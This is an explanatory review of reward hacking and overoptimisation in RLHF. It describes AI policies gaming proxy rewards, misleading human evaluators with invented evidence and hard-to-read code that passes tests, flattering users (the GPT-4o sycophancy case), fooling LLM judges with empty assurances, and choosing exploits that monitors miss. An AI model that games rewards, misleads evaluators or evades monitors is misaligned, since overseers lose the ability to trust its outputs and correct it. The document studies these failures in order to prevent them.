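A second version, called lookahead, does not need that knowledge. It estimates the error from how the reward model's last update changed the score. If the update lowered an output's score, the method assumes that the reward model still overrates that output.

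### Tests of the correction

In a larger simulation, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 training rounds added five new outputs, and the reward model learned from the latest 50. Under standard training, the policy approached the point of highest quality and then drifted away. With the correction that used the true quality, the policy reached that point.

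Standard training largely avoided the collapse when the reward model had 256 units in each layer instead of 32. A small network cannot represent the true quality everywhere, so when retraining lowers its scores in one region, its scores elsewhere change too. The policy then moves to whichever region the network now overrates. The straight line in the one-dimensional example is the extreme case of a small model, since it has only one slope to adjust. A larger network can correct its scores in one region without changing the others.

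Keeping old data also helped, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Standard training came close to the best point when the reward model kept all 20,000 outputs from the run, but keeping the latest 500 gave no consistent improvement over keeping one. Those 500 cover only the last 100 rounds, so the reward model can still forget regions that the policy left earlier.

Gauthier and colleagues then trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt. Standard training picked the answer with the highest proxy reward, while the corrected versions added their correction to the reward first. The policy then trained on the chosen answer. After training, the language model Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which invite a common misconception.

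| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is weak evidence of what developers could achieve, because the correction used the labeller's true preferences for all eight answers, while standard training had a label only for the answer it picked. The lookahead version is the practical one, but its advantage is small: it won 52.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

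Some of the gains may also come from caution. When asked what share of the brain people use, the policy from standard training falsely answered 2%, while the policy trained with true preferences declined to answer. None of the comparisons included the starting model, so they do not establish that standard training had collapsed.

The labels came from a frozen copy of the same small Llama model, which scored each answer by the probability it assigned to the tokens. "True quality" in this experiment therefore means high probability under a small language model, which is very different from human judgement.

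The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), so that each policy leads to exactly one reward model. In the neural-network simulation, this assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked, though at most of them the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one. In the Llama experiment, the researchers trained only the reward model's last layer, which makes the loss convex and avoids the problem. Developers normally train many more of a reward model's parameters, and the experiment provides no evidence about that case.

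### Labels that give no reason

A comparison records which output is better but not why. If a policy's better answers tend to share some irrelevant feature, the reward model will learn to favour that feature even when the labels are accurate. *Alignment Tampering* tests this with a policy built to have the problem. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not, with roughly equal probability.

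GPT-4.1 labelled the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But better answers tended to contain the keyword, so in 41% of the training pairs the preferred answer contained it and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. A survey of human labellers gave a similar split, 36% against 1.3%. After PPO, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. Selecting the best of several answers also amplified nine other, more serious biases, including promotion of particular brands and claims that one gender is superior.

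Retraining in rounds did not remove the bias without lowering the quality of the answers. To learn that the keyword is irrelevant, a reward model needs comparisons that include good answers without it, and this policy rarely wrote such answers. More accurate labelling cannot correct this kind of fault, because the labels are already right. The experiment does not show how often such biases arise by accident.

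### When labellers approve wrong answers

Labellers can also misjudge the outputs themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such mistakes more common. Their policies either answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The reward for answers came from two reward models, one general and one specific to the task, and the reward for programs came from passing two simple tests.

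| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it made wrong answers harder to spot. With the general reward model, people caught about 53 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 30 afterwards. Trained policies invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. If developers had used these judgements as labels for another round of training, the labels would have included fewer corrections.

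For some time this was the standard example of ordinary RLHF teaching a model to mislead people, but a later replication casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models were not given the stories. The policy therefore could not learn to answer most of the questions correctly, and the reward models could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

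Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell as the reward rose in the original experiment.

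Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were missing some text. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional and realistic, because people checking a model's work often cannot read everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper does not mention this.

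The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about RLHF on tasks that a policy can learn to do correctly. They remain relevant to the tasks Gleave worried about, which are too complex for people to judge, because training on them can still make answers more persuasive.

### User feedback and GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues think that users' ratings of their own conversations are more likely to lead to misleading behaviour than paid annotators' ratings. OpenAI had a well-documented problem with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

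According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the balanced answer leads by 0.05. If user feedback gets 60% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training will push the policy towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights or a test of each change separately, so the exact contribution of the user ratings is unknown.

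OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users also went well. Those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal its faults. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

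Three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because the ratings accurately recorded what users liked in the moment. OpenAI corrected the model because it watched how people used it and treated the behaviour as a fault, even though users had rated it well.

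### Models that label their own training data

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some methods replace them with labels from the models being trained. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train the policy against the current reward model, then have the old and new policies answer the same prompts. They label the new policy's answer as better and retrain the reward model on these pairs, mixed with some of the earlier preference data.

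The rule makes sense if training usually improves the policy. But suppose 80% of the new answers are better and the other 20% are worse because they contain an exploit. The labels are then 80% accurate overall but wrong in every case that involves the exploit, so retraining on them teaches the reward model to score the exploit higher.

Shi and colleagues use the current reward model to filter the pairs, discarding a pair only if the model scores the new answer lower than the old one by more than a standard deviation of its scores. An exploit that the model overrates therefore passes easily.

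Even so, two policy updates raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three updates against a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because it improved on reasoning. The updated reward model was also better than the original for training a policy from the Mistral family, so it and the Llama policy had not merely adapted to each other.

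These measures could miss some exploits. The initial reward model was FsfairX, which strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the policy learned to use more bold text, the labelling rule would strengthen the reward model's preference for it. The judge on AlpacaEval 2 was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which has the same bias. The benchmark adjusts for length but not for formatting.

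In a longer run, Shi and colleagues divided the policy's prompts into four sets and trained for four rounds. In each round, the current reward model compared the new policy with the previous one.

| Round | New policy's win rate according to the reward model | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

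In the fourth round, the reward model still rated the new policy higher, although the outside measure had fallen. Another retraining step would have labelled the worse policy's answers as better. Shi and colleagues avoid this by stopping when the internal win rate drops below 60%, and they warn that unlimited rounds could lead to overoptimisation. The threshold worked here, but that is evidence from only one failure, and a policy that had found a strong exploit could win far more than 60% of these comparisons.

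*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of methods in which models learn from their own feedback, warns that repeated cycles can amplify a model's initial biases. Experiments suggest that whether this happens depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each generation on its predecessor's outputs. When the models only learned to imitate those outputs, the traits usually stayed level or faded, and in one series of 270 runs, only 12 amplified a trait.

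Preference training was riskier. Roe and colleagues trained policies directly on pairs that always ranked the latest model's answer above the original model's, a rule much like the one in Mutual-Taught. When each cycle continued from the previous model, traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

The rule in these experiments did not depend on quality, so the experiments are harsher than a loop with a reasonable reward model. They still give developers a second reason to restart the policy each round, besides the loss of variety that Wolf and colleagues observed. Shi and colleagues continued from the latest policy within their main run, but when they repeated the whole procedure, they restarted both the policy and the reward model and used the earlier versions only to generate data. Both models improved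 further.

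## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

Developers can accept that the reward model has exploits and keep the policy from moving far enough to reach them, rather than trying to make the reward more accurate by searching for exploits, combining reward models or collecting new labels. They don't need a list of exploits to do this, but they do need some idea of where the reward model stops being reliable.

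### Early stopping, KL penalties and reward caps

A developer who stopped training when gold reward peaked would avoid overoptimisation, but the proxy reward doesn't show when that happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and a reward function as a direction in the same space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to turn. If the true reward's direction is at most 30 degrees from the proxy's, a step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward. The rule therefore stops training when the boundary would force a step outside those 60 degrees.

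In grid worlds and other small simulated environments, true reward fell during training in 19.3% of 30,400 tests. The stopping rule can also end training too early and miss further gains in true reward. Nobody has a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards for a language model, so developers need an outside signal to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations get worse. It had 98% precision and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but only in simulation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when a detector finds signs of exploitation, which worked better than a KL penalty on Llama 2 7B.

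With a KL penalty, the developer chooses a weight, β, instead of a stopping time. In the earlier example with three outputs, a weight of 0.1 improved true acceptability and a weight of 0.02 reduced it, but the proxy reward rose in both cases. The developer therefore has to know roughly how bad the reward model's errors are before choosing β.

The third option is to limit the reward itself, either with a hard cap, as Chen and colleagues did against length bias, or with a saturating transform that flattens gradually. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose the transform

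1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀))),

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r₀ the score of an answer from the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer. It rises fastest when the two answers score equally, as they do on average at the start of training, and never exceeds 1.

Suppose the starting model's answer scores 0, a good answer 2 and an exploit 6. The transform turns the last two scores into 0.88 and 0.998, so the exploit's lead shrinks from 4 to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy then multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the good answer by about 3, instead of by e⁴⁰. But the exploit still ranks first. With β = 0.005, the penalty weight Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the factor is about 14 billion. With a penalty this weak, the transform mainly slows the policy's approach to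 the exploit.

Slowing it made a large difference in those experiments, which trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. After one pass through the prompts, the policy with the transform won 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. Plain PPO won 0.1%, ODIN 0% and WARM 60.7%. In separate runs, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so the low β partly explains plain PPO's collapse.

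On a second pass, WARM's win rate declined, while the win rate with the transformed reward stayed high. The transform hardly improved the best checkpoint, but it kept the policy near its best for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The transformed reward also levelled off during this period, which gave a usable signal to stop.

The benefit was smaller with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without the transform, and ended at about 62% with it. Fu and colleagues think the transform helps mostly by stabilising the critic, a network that PPO uses to predict future reward and that GRPO does not have. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which may undo some of the flattening.

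| Method | What the developer needs to know in advance |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | When true quality peaks, or an outside measure that reveals it |
| KL penalty | How much weight the reward model's errors call for |
| Reward cap or saturating transform | The score above which the reward model is unreliable |

Fu and colleagues estimated the last of these for their reward model. The model's predicted preference tracked the win rate judged by another language model until the prediction reached about 0.8, and was a poor guide beyond that. Finding that level required outside judgements of the policy's answers, much as early stopping does.

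### When a small KL divergence is not enough

KL divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so a policy can do something extreme at little cost if it does so rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can defeat a KL penalty completely when the reward has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally,

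exp(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails. Normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

The theorem states that if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence. Such a policy can be constructed by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities of the outputs above t the same. This raises the average reward by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs now score more than t. As t grows, the gain comes from fewer, more extreme outputs.

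The table compares two starting distributions, with c = 10. The first has a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ (for x ≥ 1). The second has a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ˣ. The average reward rises by about 15 for the first and 10 for the second, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
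|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can gain reward with almost no KL divergence, so no practical value of β would prevent it. If the heavy tail comes from errors that are independent of quality, and quality itself has a light tail, the extreme outputs are on average no better than the starting model's. Proxy reward can then grow without limit while true quality stays at the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the optimisation method, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together.

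The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Pythia's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and it would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Neither test suggests that a policy could exploit these reward models while keeping its KL divergence small, though a stronger search might find higher scores.

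Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper bound. Overoptimisation still happens with ordinary reward models, which the researchers attribute to error and quality not being independent in practice. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model scores every output correctly except those with quality between −1 and 1, which get large random errors. Nearly all the highest scores will then belong to overrated outputs in that range, and selecting for still higher scores never raises quality much above 1.

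A bounded reward has no heavy tail, so capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case. But a cap can also introduce an error. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another remedy is to replace KL divergence with a measure that penalises rare, extreme changes more heavily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting one such family, the Rényi divergences, prevents unlimited reward inflation for a class of heavy tails lighter than power laws.

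### A penalty derived from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* derives a similar measure by requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. When a policy behaves differently from the starting one, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, higher average speed went with shorter journey times as long as cars drove the way people normally do. A policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

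Let ρ be the correlation under the starting policy. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the starting policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, both in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards. The paper proves that

G ≥ (1/ρ) × [G̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

The sum is over all outputs or, for an agent that takes many steps, over all combinations of situation and action. Training a policy to maximise the right-hand side means maximising proxy reward minus a penalty on the square root of χ². The penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation is lower.

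KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become, while chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The example with three outputs, where the correlation is 0.82, also shows the difference:

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain in true reward |
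|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good answer | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Always the exploit | 3.91 | 49 | 2.00 | −2.44 | −2.19 |

The exploit has about five times the KL divergence of the good answer but 47 times the chi-squared divergence. The bound guarantees that switching to the good answer is an improvement, but not that switching to the exploit is, even though the exploit has the higher proxy reward.

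For language models, the chi-squared penalty had little practical advantage over the KL penalty. In an RLHF experiment with a simulated true reward, the starting model scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty fell to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The researchers also chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward, which developers can't do. Measuring the correlation ρ presents the same difficulty, since it requires true rewards for a sample of outputs.

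What the penalty measured mattered more for agents. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes to individual doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the doses did not improve on the starting policy, but penalising changes in the resulting combinations of patient state and dose did.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, which gives a tighter bound. In the three-output example, the guaranteed gain from the good answer rises from 0.42 to 0.52. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's in several simulated environments, but their method also requires an assumed value for the correlation.

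### Pessimism where data are thin

Distance from the starting model is only an indirect measure of whether the reward model had enough data about an output. Pessimistic methods use the data directly, by optimising a cautious estimate of the reward, which is lower where there are fewer comparisons. Suppose answer A won 280 of 400 comparisons and answer C won its only comparison. C has the higher win rate, but the 95% lower bound on its win probability is 5%, compared with about 66% for A, so a pessimistic method chooses A.

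*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) applies this to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. It distinguishes two errors that chance can cause: a bad answer with few comparisons may look good, or a good one may look bad and lose the high probability it had in the starting model. If a bad answer's true reward is 1 lower than a good one's, it still wins a single comparison 27% of the time.

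They prove that staying close to the starting model does not prevent the first error. In their example, the starting model gives three possible answers equal probability. The data contain many comparisons of the best answer but only one comparison of a bad answer. However many comparisons there are in total, several standard methods have at least a 10% chance of producing a policy well short of the best. Favouring the bad answer does not take the policy far from the starting model, so a distance penalty does little to discourage it. The problem arises because the comparisons and the starting model have different distributions, as happens when developers reuse another model's preference data. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, distance is a better guide.

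Their method, POWER, finds a policy π that does well against an unfavourable reward function r:

max over π, min over r: L(r) + η [E_π(r) − E_b(r) + βH(π)].

L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss, so r must still fit the comparisons. E_π and E_b are the average rewards under the policy and under a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the data. H is an entropy term that favours varied outputs, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The data leave r little freedom for outputs similar to those in many comparisons, but where comparisons are few, r can be low without fitting the data much worse, so the policy gains little by producing such outputs.

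POWER does not prevent the second error, so the researchers add dynamic labels, which change during training so that rarely compared pairs soon stop affecting the policy. The policy then keeps the starting model's preferences on those pairs and learns from the data on the others.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 7,000 existing comparisons, the combined method had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method of this kind, had 18.5%, and a variant with a chi-squared penalty had 11.1%. When the comparisons came from the starting model, the rates were much closer, at 47.2%, 40.9% and 42.1% respectively. These results fit the theory, but the benchmark measures general quality, so some of the gain may not come from preventing exploits.

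### Checking whether an update could change sign

Training can also let the policy move far from the starting model while favouring outputs whose scores seem dependable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that recent recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo drop the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, but that dropping it with a reward model risks exploitation. They suggest penalising the size of the policy's gradient instead, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a slight change in the answer would greatly change its score. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but it has no clear way to avoid a broad region where the reward model is consistently wrong.

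*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, April 2026) proposes checking each output separately. In the GRPO variant it uses, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training therefore changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

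The method calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign. If A is the advantage, h the list of features from which the final layer computes the score, and h̄ the group's average of those lists, the smallest such change is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how large an error in the reward model to allow for. Suppose ε = 0.06. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 from the group's average features has Δ = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so its advantage is multiplied by 0.76. An answer with an advantage of 0.3 at a distance of 10 has Δ = 0.03, so its advantage is multiplied by −1, and training makes the answer less probable even though it scored above average. Ono and colleagues set ε from each batch and report that 40% of the updates change direction at one setting.

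They tested the method with larger models as the gold standard. The table gives win rates against human-written reference answers. "Best alternative" is the best of three other methods for preventing exploitation, one of which uses an ensemble.

| Task and policy | Starting model | Standard training | Best alternative | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
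| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The largest gain came with the smallest reward model, and some of the other gains were within the variation between runs. For Pythia 1B, the method ended with a higher gold reward than the peak of standard training, so it did better than perfectly timed early stopping would have. The method added almost nothing to training time. But when the researchers cut the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the method. They also chose the settings for every method by gold win rate, which a developer could not do.

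A large Δ means only that the sign is stable. If a reward model has firmly learned that longer answers are better, a small change to its final layer won't reverse that preference, and the method will treat the resulting updates as reliable. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members learn the same fault.

### The good outputs that limits exclude

Penalties based on distance from the starting model apply equally to good and bad outputs. Suppose the starting model produces a kind of answer once in a billion draws. A policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least 20.7 nats from the starting model, whether the answer is a brilliant solution or an exploit. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the best policy can multiply the answer's probability relative to other answers by at most e¹⁰, about 22,000, so it would stay rare however good it was. Early stopping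 prevents whatever the policy would have learned later, and a saturating reward gives nearly the same score to a very good answer and an outstanding one. Pessimism and the sign method don't measure distance, but they also hold back good answers if the reward model has little evidence about them.

Rashidinejad and Tian call this loss underoptimisation. They point out that lowering β may not fix it, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve on one prompt can cause overoptimisation on another. The loss matters most for the tasks Gleave had in mind, where a model has to do better than any human example it has seen. The best answers to those tasks may be as unfamiliar to the reward model as the exploits are, so developers need new judgements of those answers to tell the two apart.

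## Replacing the learned score with rules, rubrics and monitors

For some tasks, developers do not need a reward model because a program can judge unfamiliar answers as easily as familiar ones. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code and check what it returns. When no program can judge the task, developers can have a language model grade each output against written criteria. They can also keep a reward they know to be faulty and add a monitor, a separate system that inspects outputs for signs of an exploit.

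### Rewards from fixed rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier for the policy to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek therefore used predefined rules for reasoning tasks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rules for the first version checked whether the output followed the required format and whether the answer was right, by matching it to a known answer or running the code. In the last stage of training, once the policy could reason well, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety but kept the rules for reasoning tasks.

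Answer matching checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning gets the full reward if it happens to reach the right number. A policy that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the full reward on average. A crude matching program can also reject a correct answer, such as "1/2" when the stored solution is "0.5".

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they contain. A program that gives wrong results on 5% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and fifty tests with probability of about 8%. Those figures assume that the program's errors are independent of the choice of tests. Training undermines that assumption because it reinforces any code that passes, including code that works only on the kinds of input the tests usually cover.

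When a check is faulty, developers can at least read it and correct the line that lets bad answers through. The larger limitation is that many tasks have no such check. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a reliable reward is inherently hard to build for some of them.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric breaks quality down into separate criteria, and a language model decides whether an output meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model also writes the rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. It sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. The usual reward is a weighted sum,

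R = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for explaining how the medicine works, 1 for a friendly tone and 1 for brevity. An unfriendly, rambling answer that states the dose but doesn't explain how the medicine works gets 5 of the 10 points, a score of 0.5. A friendly, brief answer that explains how the medicine works but leaves out the dose also scores 0.5, even though the omission could be dangerous.

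Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise fixed points for this reason, and because the points do not reflect how well a criterion separates the policy's current outputs. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In its standard form, an output of quality q meets the criterion with probability

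1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b))).

The reward then depends on what the whole pattern of verdicts implies about q. The method assumes that better outputs are more likely to meet each criterion. An exploit violates this assumption because the policy has found a way to meet a criterion without producing a good output.

Rubric rewards can improve a policy. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. But the paper also used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The score came from the same kind of grading as the reward, so the gains could include answers that only appear to meet the criteria.

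Rubrics also need patching by hand when a policy exploits a loosely worded criterion. For *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), researchers examined earlier training runs and added rubric items to counter the exploits they found. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to train safer agents, found that rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those written by language models. This suggests that the revisers mostly tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague.

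*AMARIS* (2026) automates the revisions by having a language model rewrite part of the rubric during training and record lessons for later, while a core set of criteria stays fixed. Its instructions include a sample entry about a criterion for wit that led to sarcasm and needed tightening. The cycle of exploit and patch continues, but a language model writes the patches instead of a developer. People can check these patches more easily than changes to a reward model's parameters because they are in plain language.

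The model that applies the rubric can be exploited too, however well people write the criteria. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution, even a single meaningless token. The fix was again a patch, which added examples of empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data. That corrects a known fault, but Rentschler and Roberts' policies exploited a different one by learning to write empty assurances that their answers were correct.

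### What a penalty makes worthwhile

Instead of replacing a faulty reward, developers can withhold it whenever a monitor detects an exploit. The effect depends on which exploits the monitor misses. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses the incentives with a simple model of training in which the policy can work honestly, use an exploit that the monitor usually detects, or use one that it often misses. Some tasks in the model cannot be solved honestly, and the policy may not know which.

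Let w be the probability that a task is unsolvable, e the cost of honest effort, k the cost of exploiting the reward, and c the extra cost of the exploit that is harder to detect. The monitor detects the two exploits with probabilities d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is the larger. With a full reward of 1, the expected payoffs under the penalty are:

honest work: (1 − w)(1 − e)

easily detected exploit: 1 − d₁ − k

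often missed exploit: 1 − d₂ − c − k

For example, let e = 0.2, k = 0.05, c = 0.05, d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.3. The last column below gives the payoffs if developers fix the flaw so that neither exploit earns any reward, detected or not.

| Action | No patch | Penalty when detected | Flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work when half of such tasks are unsolvable | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
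| Easily detected exploit | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Often missed exploit | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

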